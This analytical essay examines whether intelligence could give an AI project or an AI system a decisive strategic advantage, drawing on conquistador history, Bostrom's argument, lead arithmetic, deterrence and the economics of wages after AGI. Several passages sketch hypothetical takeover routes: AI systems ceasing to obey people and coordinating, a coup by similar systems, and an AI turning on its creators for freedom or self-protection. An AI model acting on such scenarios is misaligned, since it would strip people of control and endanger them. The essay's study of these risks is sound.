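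AI systems are well suited to cultural learning, so this is less reassuring than it may sound. Ngo lists duplication, cooperation and cultural learning among the ways in which AGIs could develop into a superintelligence. A surgeon trains for many years, and her students must spend years learning the part of her knowledge that she can teach, but a developer can copy a trained AI system in full, as often as the available computers allow. Language models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that Burke and Wills lacked.

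This advantage has limits. Identical copies have the same blind spots, whereas human cultures improve partly because different people try different things. A discovery by one copy also reaches the rest only if the developer includes it in further training or the copy records it where others can find it.

The cultural explanation also weakens the comparison with gorillas, because gorillas could never take part in human culture. People could read what AI systems wrote, use the medicines they designed and copy their methods, so part of any machine advantage would spread to humans. That would stop if the systems withheld their discoveries or if their work became too complex for people to follow.

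### Whether the cleverest people have the most power

If intelligence brings power, it should do so among humans too. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, compares the heads of Swedish companies with the rest of the male population. Sweden had compulsory military service, and the armed forces tested nearly every man at 18. The study covers 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

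The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83% of the men and was taller than 74% of them. He scored higher than 92% on "noncognitive ability", a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. On a weighted combination of the three traits he scored higher than 95%, and his income was higher than that of 99.9%.

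The typical head of a large company was therefore clever but not exceptionally so, since about 17% of the men, some 220,000 people, had higher cognitive scores. These chief executives scored slightly lower than doctors, lawyers and engineers. Noncognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, with a weight of 58% against 31% for cognitive ability. An extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

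Cognitive ability still helped. The 4% of men in the top band made up 17% of large-company chief executives, and chief executives' scores rose with company size. But all three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay these executives received. Adams and colleagues suggest that such traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

Some very clever people may not want to run a large company. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues considered this explanation. It cannot account for everything, because about 18,000 men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive had chosen careers in management, and 3,610 of them ran smaller companies. Part of the reason more of them didn't run large companies is that there were few such jobs. Only about 150 men in the study held one, so most able managers would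 have missed out however Sweden filled those posts.

The study is a limited test of premise 2, because running a company is a modest kind of power and the armed forces reported scores in only nine bands. A man cleverer than 97% of his contemporaries got the same score as one cleverer than all of them, so the data cannot show how much extreme intelligence helps.

History suggests that greater intelligence often brings little power without a position of authority. In July 1945, 70 scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb project signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing terms of surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. As president, Truman had the final say over the scientists without needing to understand nuclear physics.

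Defenders of premise 2 usually reply that all humans are close together on any scale of intelligence that includes other animals. The cleverest and least clever people have very similar brains, so luck, ambition and family connections can easily outweigh the difference between them. A wrestler who is two kilograms heavier than his opponent often loses, but neither man could beat a bear, and defenders expect a superintelligence to have a similarly large advantage over humans.

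The reply is right that weak effects over a small range do not rule out large effects over a bigger one. But it assumes that chimpanzees, people and machines can be placed on a single scale. The experiment with apes and toddlers gives some reason to doubt this, because the toddlers matched the chimpanzees on one set of tasks and were far ahead on another. If culture produced much of the gap between adult humans and chimpanzees, that gap is also weaker evidence of what a better brain can do on its own.

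Defenders who make this reply also concede that a small lead over the best humans might bring little power. Premise 2 would then apply only to systems that are far ahead of people, and evidence that a system narrowly beats human experts would not support it. However, much of what the Swedish psychologists called noncognitive ability, such as persistence and calm under pressure, might come easily to a machine that never gets tired. Its advantage over people would then be larger than a comparison of cognitive scores suggests.

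### Small groups that conquered large societies

In his AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, uses military history to challenge the assumption that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés gained an audience with the emperor, took him hostage and ruled through him. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés allied with the rival city of Tlaxcala, attacked again in May 1521 and won.

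In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor at a meeting and later ruled through puppet emperors, although Spain did not fully control the region until 1572. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese troops. Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

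Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He believes they would have lacked the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests and their opponents had had no chance to acquire. He concludes that a similar advantage in planning and persuasion could be enough for an AI system to take over, even without godlike technology.

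But on this account, the invaders won through experience and equipment, and need not have been more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI system would have experience of taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might provide the same benefits. Premise 2 depends on that suggestion being true, and the conquests cannot establish it. He may also underrate the invaders' technology, since neither American empire had iron weapons, horses or guns.

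The main historical objection, made by Matthew Barnett in a reply to the essay, is that the conquests succeeded mostly because of smallpox and other Old World diseases. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war. Disease eventually killed an estimated 60 to 90 percent of the population. Barnett pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

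Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease, and that even a society with a tenth of its former strength would have been vastly stronger than Pizarro's 168 men. Barnett answered that a society does not keep a tenth of its strength after losing nine-tenths of its people, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos and disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

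The order of events in Mexico gives each of them some support. Cortés captured the emperor and won allies before smallpox struck, so disease does not explain how he got so far with so few men. But his first attempt ended in defeat, and he took the city for good only after the epidemic. Disease does not complicate the case of Albuquerque, but his campaign is a weaker precedent for world domination because he seized ports rather than empires and had more support from home. He also failed to capture Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

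Local allies also complicate the evidence from the Spanish conquest. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, objected that far more than a few hundred men had defeated the Aztecs. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could have human allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the system advising one of them and somehow in charge by the end.

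This is a good answer to anyone who imagines robots fighting humans. It also means a takeover would depend on existing human conflicts and on people who expected to gain from helping. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies. People who know that history may be harder to recruit, though warring factions have often accepted help from dangerous allies.

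The remaining objection is that the conquerors were lucky. A search for tiny armies that overthrew empires will find some, just as a search for lottery winners will. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He also says that he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro when he began, predicted a similar case from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. However, the cases are not independent, because Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

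Some Spanish commanders with similar advantages failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. In Chile, the Mapuche killed Pedro de Valdivia, one of Pizarro's former officers, in 1553 and kept most of their territory until the late nineteenth century.

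## How a lead in intelligence could become world dominance

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. Nobody has ever conquered the world, though Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires.

If the holder of this advantage uses it, the result may be a singleton, which Bostrom defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his full definition, under which the agency must also be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world government would qualify, as would a set of global rules strong enough to enforce themselves, so a singleton need not be a tyranny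 or a machine.

The standard for a decisive strategic advantage rises as opponents improve. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every move opponents could make, so a single hidden missile submarine might be enough to deny someone the advantage. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires only that an actor be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. An enforceable treaty that put all advanced AI work in one international laboratory could meet this test without a war.

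### Advantage over rivals and advantage over humanity

People often use the same name for two different claims. One is that one AI project gains the advantage over its rivals, so that the company or government behind it could rule everyone else. The other is that an AI system gains the advantage over humanity, including its owners.

Either can be true without the other. An obedient superintelligence would give its government power over other countries, but would have no power of its own. Now suppose five companies deploy equally good systems. If all five systems stopped obeying people and worked together, they could have an advantage over humanity that none of the companies had over the others.

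In her notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace adds that the copies of one AI program could together outperform the whole human race without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, because different owners would control the copies and use them for different purposes. She calls this the usual outcome for new technology.

The two claims need different evidence. A small gap between the leading laboratories is evidence against the first, but only weak evidence against the second, which depends on how the systems compare with people and with any AI tools that still obey them. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) considers only the second and allows several systems to hold the advantage jointly. For the sake of analysis, it also assumes that the harm comes from what the systems do with the advantage, not from the advantage itself. An AI advantage over humanity does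 not require a sudden leap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) describes four routes to it, including a gradual transfer of economic control to AI systems.

### From a lead to a position nobody can contest

Bostrom's argument for the first claim has roughly five steps:

1. One project gets ahead. In his historical examples, the leader was between a few months and a few years in front.
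2. Its system takes over much of the work of improving AI, and progress speeds up.
3. The gap in ability widens, because the leader is already in the fast phase while its rivals are still in the slow one.
4. The project, or the system itself, turns its ability into money, computing power, new technology and influence.
5. It uses these to stop anyone else from catching up.

Step 2 depends on Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement, which is the skilled effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve further. Doubling the effort therefore doubles the rate, unless recalcitrance doubles too, in which case the rate stays the same. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, summarizes his reasoning as a chain in which low recalcitrance leads to an intelligence explosion, the explosion leads to a decisive advantage, and the advantage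 settles humanity's fate. If recalcitrance turns out to be high, this reasoning no longer leads to an intelligence explosion or to the steps that follow from it.

Grace observes that until a system contributes most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that rivals are improving at a similar rate. The leader would therefore pull away only after that point. Bostrom replies that a second project could begin its own rapid growth before the first had finished and still be far behind when the first reached superintelligence.

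A project's lead could shrink if its ideas leak, or if a government regulates it or seizes its earnings. A state that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to watch the leading project or take it over, although a small project designed for secrecy might escape notice. But a project staffed largely by dependable AI systems would be less vulnerable to betrayal than a human conspiracy, because fewer people could talk or change sides.

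Step 5 requires the leader to be willing to act. This is a premise about motives, so evidence about ability cannot support it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more willing than a human group, partly because people are averse to risk. One of Grace's readers gave the example that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, while a machine that wanted as many resources as possible and did not care about safety might accept.

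### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and ability doubles every D months. The leader's ability divided by the follower's is then 2<sup>L/D</sup>. For a lead of four months, this gives:

| Time for ability to double (D) | Leader's ability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 |

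A four-month lead can therefore be a slight edge or a sixteenfold one, depending on how fast ability grows. But fast growth alone does not widen the ratio between leader and follower, which stays the same as long as the doubling time does. If ability keeps doubling every four months, a leader who is four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower today and will still be twice as capable in ten years.

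The ratio between the leader's ability and the follower's grows if progress accelerates. Suppose both projects start with an ability of 1, and their first four doublings take four months, two months, one month and half a month. The follower starts four months late.

| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
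| 7.5 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 |

This example illustrates step 3 of Bostrom's argument. The follower's relative position has become much worse, even though it will still reach 16 four months after the leader did. If growth stops at 16, the leader has only those four months to do something irreversible.

The ratio also grows if the leader holds others back. If the leader doubles its ability every four months and slows its rival to doubling every six, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one year and eightfold after two.

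However, power does not necessarily grow in proportion to ability. A government whose analysts read intercepted messages sixteen times faster does not have sixteen times as many ships. Nobody knows how much power a given lead in intelligence would bring, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open questions what a decisive advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would take.

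In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimates how long a lead one team would need to outcompete the rest of the world. He argues that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better method still does less research than everyone else combined. To overcome this, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive, which takes about 13 doublings. If ability turned into productivity one for one, the team would need a lead of nearly four and a half years with ability doubling every four months, or 13 months with ability doubling every month. A company that spent 100 billion dollars would need to become only 100 times more productive, which would take a lead of a little over two years at a four-month doubling time.

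One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world, since it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments are more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than to let it rob them. He did allow that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if some resource, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. He thought this unlikely, particularly if people saw it coming.

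### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The United States did not attack in those four years, though several senior American officers wanted a preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, also wanted one for a time and proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

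Whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to rule the world is disputed. One of Grace's readers thought it might have done so by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. In practice, the monopoly did not even stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin, so the ability to destroy cities was not enough to dictate policy to a large and determined state.

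The Americans were also unwilling to use the nuclear weapons they had. Pimpale quotes Dwight Eisenhower's objection to nuclear war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Eisenhower became president after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. His objection would have been just as valid in 1947, but a dictator or a machine might not share it.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) treats the length of the American lead as encouraging for a would-be leader. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years. Believers in a decisive advantage can add that an atomic bomb cannot design its successor, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Four years of sole possession might therefore be worth much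 more than they were in 1945. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the American monopoly supports Bostrom's argument only when combined with a forecast of rapid growth.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose writing on AI and national security has been widely read in Washington, cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

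Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to one of 20 or 30. He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, even a few months could be decisive.

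The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that a moderate lead in technology can make a large army helpless, but much weaker evidence that such a lead brings domination. The coalition assembled its forces in Saudi Arabia without interference and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Saddam Hussein then stayed in power for another 12 years. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks, but governing the country was much harder than defeating its army, and the United States spent years fighting an insurgency.

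*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it. The Gulf War is at most an example of subnuclear dominance, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

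Aschenbrenner believes a lead of a couple of years would be enough to disarm a nuclear rival, because better sensors could find its submarines and automated factories could build missile defences in enormous numbers. He may be right, but the attacker would have to trust an untested system to work almost perfectly the first time, since a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

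### How fast AI systems would improve

Bostrom's argument is easiest to accept if a project could go from roughly human ability to outperforming the whole world in less than a month. According to Grace, people who deny that one project will dictate the future often do so because they don't believe a project could improve that fast.

Grace quotes the economist Robin Hanson's recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) "make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered more. If progress consists of many small improvements, a large field will find them faster than any single project.

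Hanson left the field long before modern neural networks, so his experience is dated. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did make a large difference. But its inventors at Google published it in 2017, and competitors were using it within a few years. A breakthrough gives its owner a lasting advantage only if the owner recognises its value and keeps it secret.

The philosopher David Thorstad has also argued against the idea of rapid self-improvement, partly on the ground that good ideas become harder to find. Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the difficulty increases. If AI systems do all the research and their output rises in line with their ability, growth accelerates when each doubling of the total research effort yields more than one doubling of ability, as in the second table above. Growth slows down when it yields less than one.

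Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard it as unresolved whether a leading AI developer would stay ahead. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. More efficient training methods could offset this, because a better system could find better methods, which would then produce an even better system. Nobody knows how soon that cycle would also run into diminishing returns.

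Progress could also be both gradual and very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Pimpale expects something similar from language models, because their long training runs make a leap within hours or weeks unlikely. Several projects could then speed up at the same time, with none far ahead.

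### Whether slow growth could still give one project the advantage

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted the sceptics' picture of the future, in which the rise of AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but happens 10 to 100 times faster, and no project suddenly pulls far ahead. He still saw a 30% or greater chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

He starts from how quickly weapons became obsolete after industrialisation. The best fleets of 1850 were useless against the iron-hulled steamships of 1860. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have taken over, but none ever got that far ahead. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are reasonably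 common in technology.

The essay also describes how a project could build such a lead without doing more research than the rest of the world. Every project can use published discoveries, but the leader keeps its own discoveries secret, so it always has access to more ideas than anyone else. This helps it find new ones faster. Kokotajlo thinks that AI companies could keep secrets better than nations did during the Industrial Revolution, when Britain tried to stop its machinery from spreading and failed.

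Other projects might respond by forming a coalition and sharing their secrets only with one another. Kokotajlo doubts that this would be easy, because AI research depends on small numbers of gifted people working closely together. A successful coalition would also be another project, and could gain the advantage itself. But a coalition of many governments would be much harder for one person or machine to control.

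Kokotajlo later decided that his main argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover 10 ideas a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone's research then runs ten times faster, rivals discover 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 secrets put the leader less than four months ahead. It would need 300 secrets to stay three years ahead.

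He compares two projects to identical cars joining a motorway. If one enters the slip road three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong tailwind supplies most of the acceleration for both, the time gap shrinks. The tailwind represents published research. A project that makes only a tenth of the discoveries it relies on will therefore tend to lose its lead as progress speeds up.

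This leaves part of the original argument intact. Kokotajlo still believes that faster progress shortens the lead a project would need, and he thinks one company could probably gain the advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research from the start. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight its government if it can take over the government from within through lobbying and political campaigning. The disagreement is then about how well governments can resist such a takeover, which measurements of AI progress cannot settle.

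### Rivals only slightly behind

People who want their country to race for AGI often assume that a system above some level of ability would give its owner power over everyone with a weaker one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether such a level exists. If development is continuous, a country with the thirtieth generation of AI might easily dominate a rival with the fifteenth, but not one with the twenty-ninth.

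They also doubt that a leader could get 15 generations ahead. A rival can train its own system on the leader's published outputs or steal the finished model, and in 2025 they judged that AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing it. Better security could change this, and AI systems could help provide it, but those systems might help attackers just as much.

The obvious answer to all of these points is an intelligence explosion, which could open a wide gap before a thief had time to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very rapid growth also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own system. A government has no decisive advantage if it can't control the system meant to provide it. On this reasoning, the conditions most likely to put one project far ahead of its rivals could also let an AI system gain the advantage over everyone, including the project.

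Their conclusions about racing follow from a simple game between two countries. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one country, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4, reduced to 3 | 2, reduced to 1 |

With the original values, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because the prize is uncertain. With these lower values, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better to race if its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a more detailed model, in which whether pausing is rational depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage and the risk of catastrophe.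 Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore lead countries to race even if the advantage would never have appeared.

### Sabotage and deterrence

A state that expects to lose everything when a rival finishes its AI project has a strong reason to stop the project first. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Any state that tried to gain dominance would expect its rivals to disable its AI project, first by espionage and sabotage and, if those failed, by attacking its data centres.

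They argue that this is already the situation. The largest data centres are visible from space and cannot be defended against modern missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere during construction. If this is right, nobody will reach step 3 of Bostrom's argument without provoking an attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might work for a while but would not last. As training methods and chips improve, a project will need fewer machines to reach a given level of ability, until there is no large target to hit. If laboratories also become good at resisting sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, and a state might fire them because of a false report about what a rival was training. Deterrence also depends on every side believing in it.

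Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt the threat. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government might hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a computer program whose abilities it could only estimate. If growth in ability accelerates, the government would also have little time to decide. In the earlier example, the leader's ability quadruples in the last six weeks.

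### Rival AI systems as a counterweight

Other AI systems might restrain the leading one. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough for dominance, and that systems just short of superintelligence might be able to resist the first system to reach it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2007 that people and many AI systems should live under a common constitution. In his proposal, the AI systems could police one another, because people would think too slowly to do it.

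This would make it harder for one project to dominate the others, but it is less clear whether it would protect people. Kokotajlo noted in a 2019 essay that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa and Asia if the other powers had not resisted. Their rivalry prevented any one of them from taking all of Africa, but they still colonised most of it between them.

People would benefit only if at least some of the powerful systems remained loyal to them. Systems built by similar methods might share the same flaws, and Kokotajlo imagines them joining forces in something like a coup. People would then have lost control to several AI systems, even though none of them dominated the rest.

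A balance of power might also be temporary. One of Grace's readers argued that rivalry between AI systems could last for centuries and still end with one system in command, and that such a "singleton" would be stable once established. The leader would only have to limit how powerful its competitors could become, not eliminate them.

### Catastrophe without domination

Most of these objections make complete domination seem less likely, but they do not show that AI systems would be harmless. Sotala therefore defines a weaker condition, a "major strategic advantage", as having technology and other strengths great enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. An AI system that destroyed civilisation and was itself destroyed in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one, because it would not have gone on to rule the world.

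Causing a catastrophe is easier than ruling the world because it does not require lasting control. A conqueror has to defeat every opponent, govern the survivors and prevent any future challenge. During the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union could have killed hundreds of millions of people, but neither could have dominated the other.

A system might also act before it was strong enough to win. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that an AI system might turn against its creators to gain more freedom to act, or to protect itself from a more powerful AI system that was about to take over, rather than to dominate the world. Its plan could fail and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Rivalry between AI systems could therefore make it less likely that one of them rules the world, but also give the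 weaker ones a reason to strike early.

This weaker advantage supports many warnings about AI, but not the conclusion that humans would lose control of their future. The survivors of a catastrophe short of extinction might still run whatever was left. A threat that never has to be carried out is the more direct route from a major advantage to lasting influence. North Korea could not conquer its neighbours, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous for anyone to remove its government.

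## How people could become obsolete without a takeover

Even if nobody gained a decisive strategic advantage, people could lose control of their future as companies and governments replaced them with machines. The argument starts with wages because most adults get their income and much of their bargaining power from work.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, provided each concentrates on what it is relatively good at. The same reasoning applies to people and machines.

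Suppose an AI system that can control a robot can write 100 reports or make 20 care visits to elderly people in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every visit it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person should therefore make visits and leave the reports to the AI system. However good the system becomes at both jobs, the person will have a relative advantage in one of them unless the system's lead is the same in both.

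Comparative advantage does not determine what she will earn, though. If anyone can buy an hour of AI work for $1, and that hour covers 20 visits, each visit costs 5 cents. Customers who think a machine's visit is just as good will not pay her more than that, so she would earn at most 5 cents an hour from visits, or one cent from writing reports.

Prices would fall too, so her position would be less dismal than it sounds. Before the machine arrived, an hour of her work produced one visit or one report. Now an hour's pay buys one visit or five reports, so she would be slightly better off if people consumed only visits and reports. But she also needs food and housing, which require land and energy that the owners of AI systems want too. If her rent stayed at $1,000 a month, she would have to make 20,000 visits a month to pay it.

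The result changes if there are too few AI hours to meet demand. If customers will pay $4 for a report, an AI hour spent on reports earns $400, so its owner would not switch it to care work for less than $20 a visit. The person can then charge up to $20, if her clients will pay that much. In general, the most she can earn per hour is one-twentieth of the price of an AI hour, so her wage depends on how fast the supply of AI hours grows. If an AI hour costs $1 to provide and sells for $400, investors will add machines as quickly as they can get chips and electricity. As they do, the price of an AI hour will fall, and so will the limit on her wage.

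In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a popular version of the optimistic argument, which compares people living alongside AGI to ants alongside people. A vastly superior being might still trade with ants because its time has other uses, but it would pay them no more than their work saved it.

### The race between automation and investment

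Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages would change on the way to AGI, which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and the rest still require a person. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others, as extra car bodies are of little use without engines.

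In this model, automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of whatever only people can do. But it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer and fewer tasks.

An example using their equations with made-up numbers shows how the balance shifts. Suppose the existing machines can do nine times as much work as the whole workforce, and β is the share of tasks that machines are able to do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output is 1 ÷ (β²/9 + (1 − β)²) until β reaches 90%, and stays at 10 after that. Wages are measured relative to what workers earned before any automation, which is set to 1.

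| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages more than quadruple, then fall all the way back before machines can do everything. Beyond 90%, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do, so some return to tasks that machines can also do. Competition then brings everyone's pay down to what an equivalent amount of machinery earns.

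Investment in machines can reverse the fall in wages as long as some tasks still require people. If machines could do 95% of tasks, quadrupling their number would raise the wage from 1 to about 3.3, because people would again be the scarce input. If machines could do every task, quadrupling their number would leave the wage at 1.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the business-as-usual case, machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period but never all of them, and wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do everything within 20 years or within five, the range Hinton gave in May 2023. Growth is about ten times faster, but wages collapse. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for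 the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises these results for a policy audience, warns that wages could fall even if full automation never arrived.

The long-run outcome depends mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh suggest they do, because the brain has finite computing capacity. They answer people who expect technology to keep creating new jobs by arguing that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. A machine that had mastered the basic operations could do the new job too.

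### Wages after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the long run, after AGI has arrived. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that any kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand or become infinitely valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production, logistics and scientific research are likely bottlenecks, while supplementary work might include hospitality, literature and academic economics. His main result is that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though they may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

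This seems to contradict Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which people should specialise in whatever they are relatively good at. Restrepo argues that specialisation would unbalance the economy. If only people made care visits, and care were a bottleneck, the supply of reports would keep growing while the supply of visits stayed fixed. Visits would become so valuable that owners would move some AI hours into care. Ricardo's theory allows for this, because a big enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their relative price.

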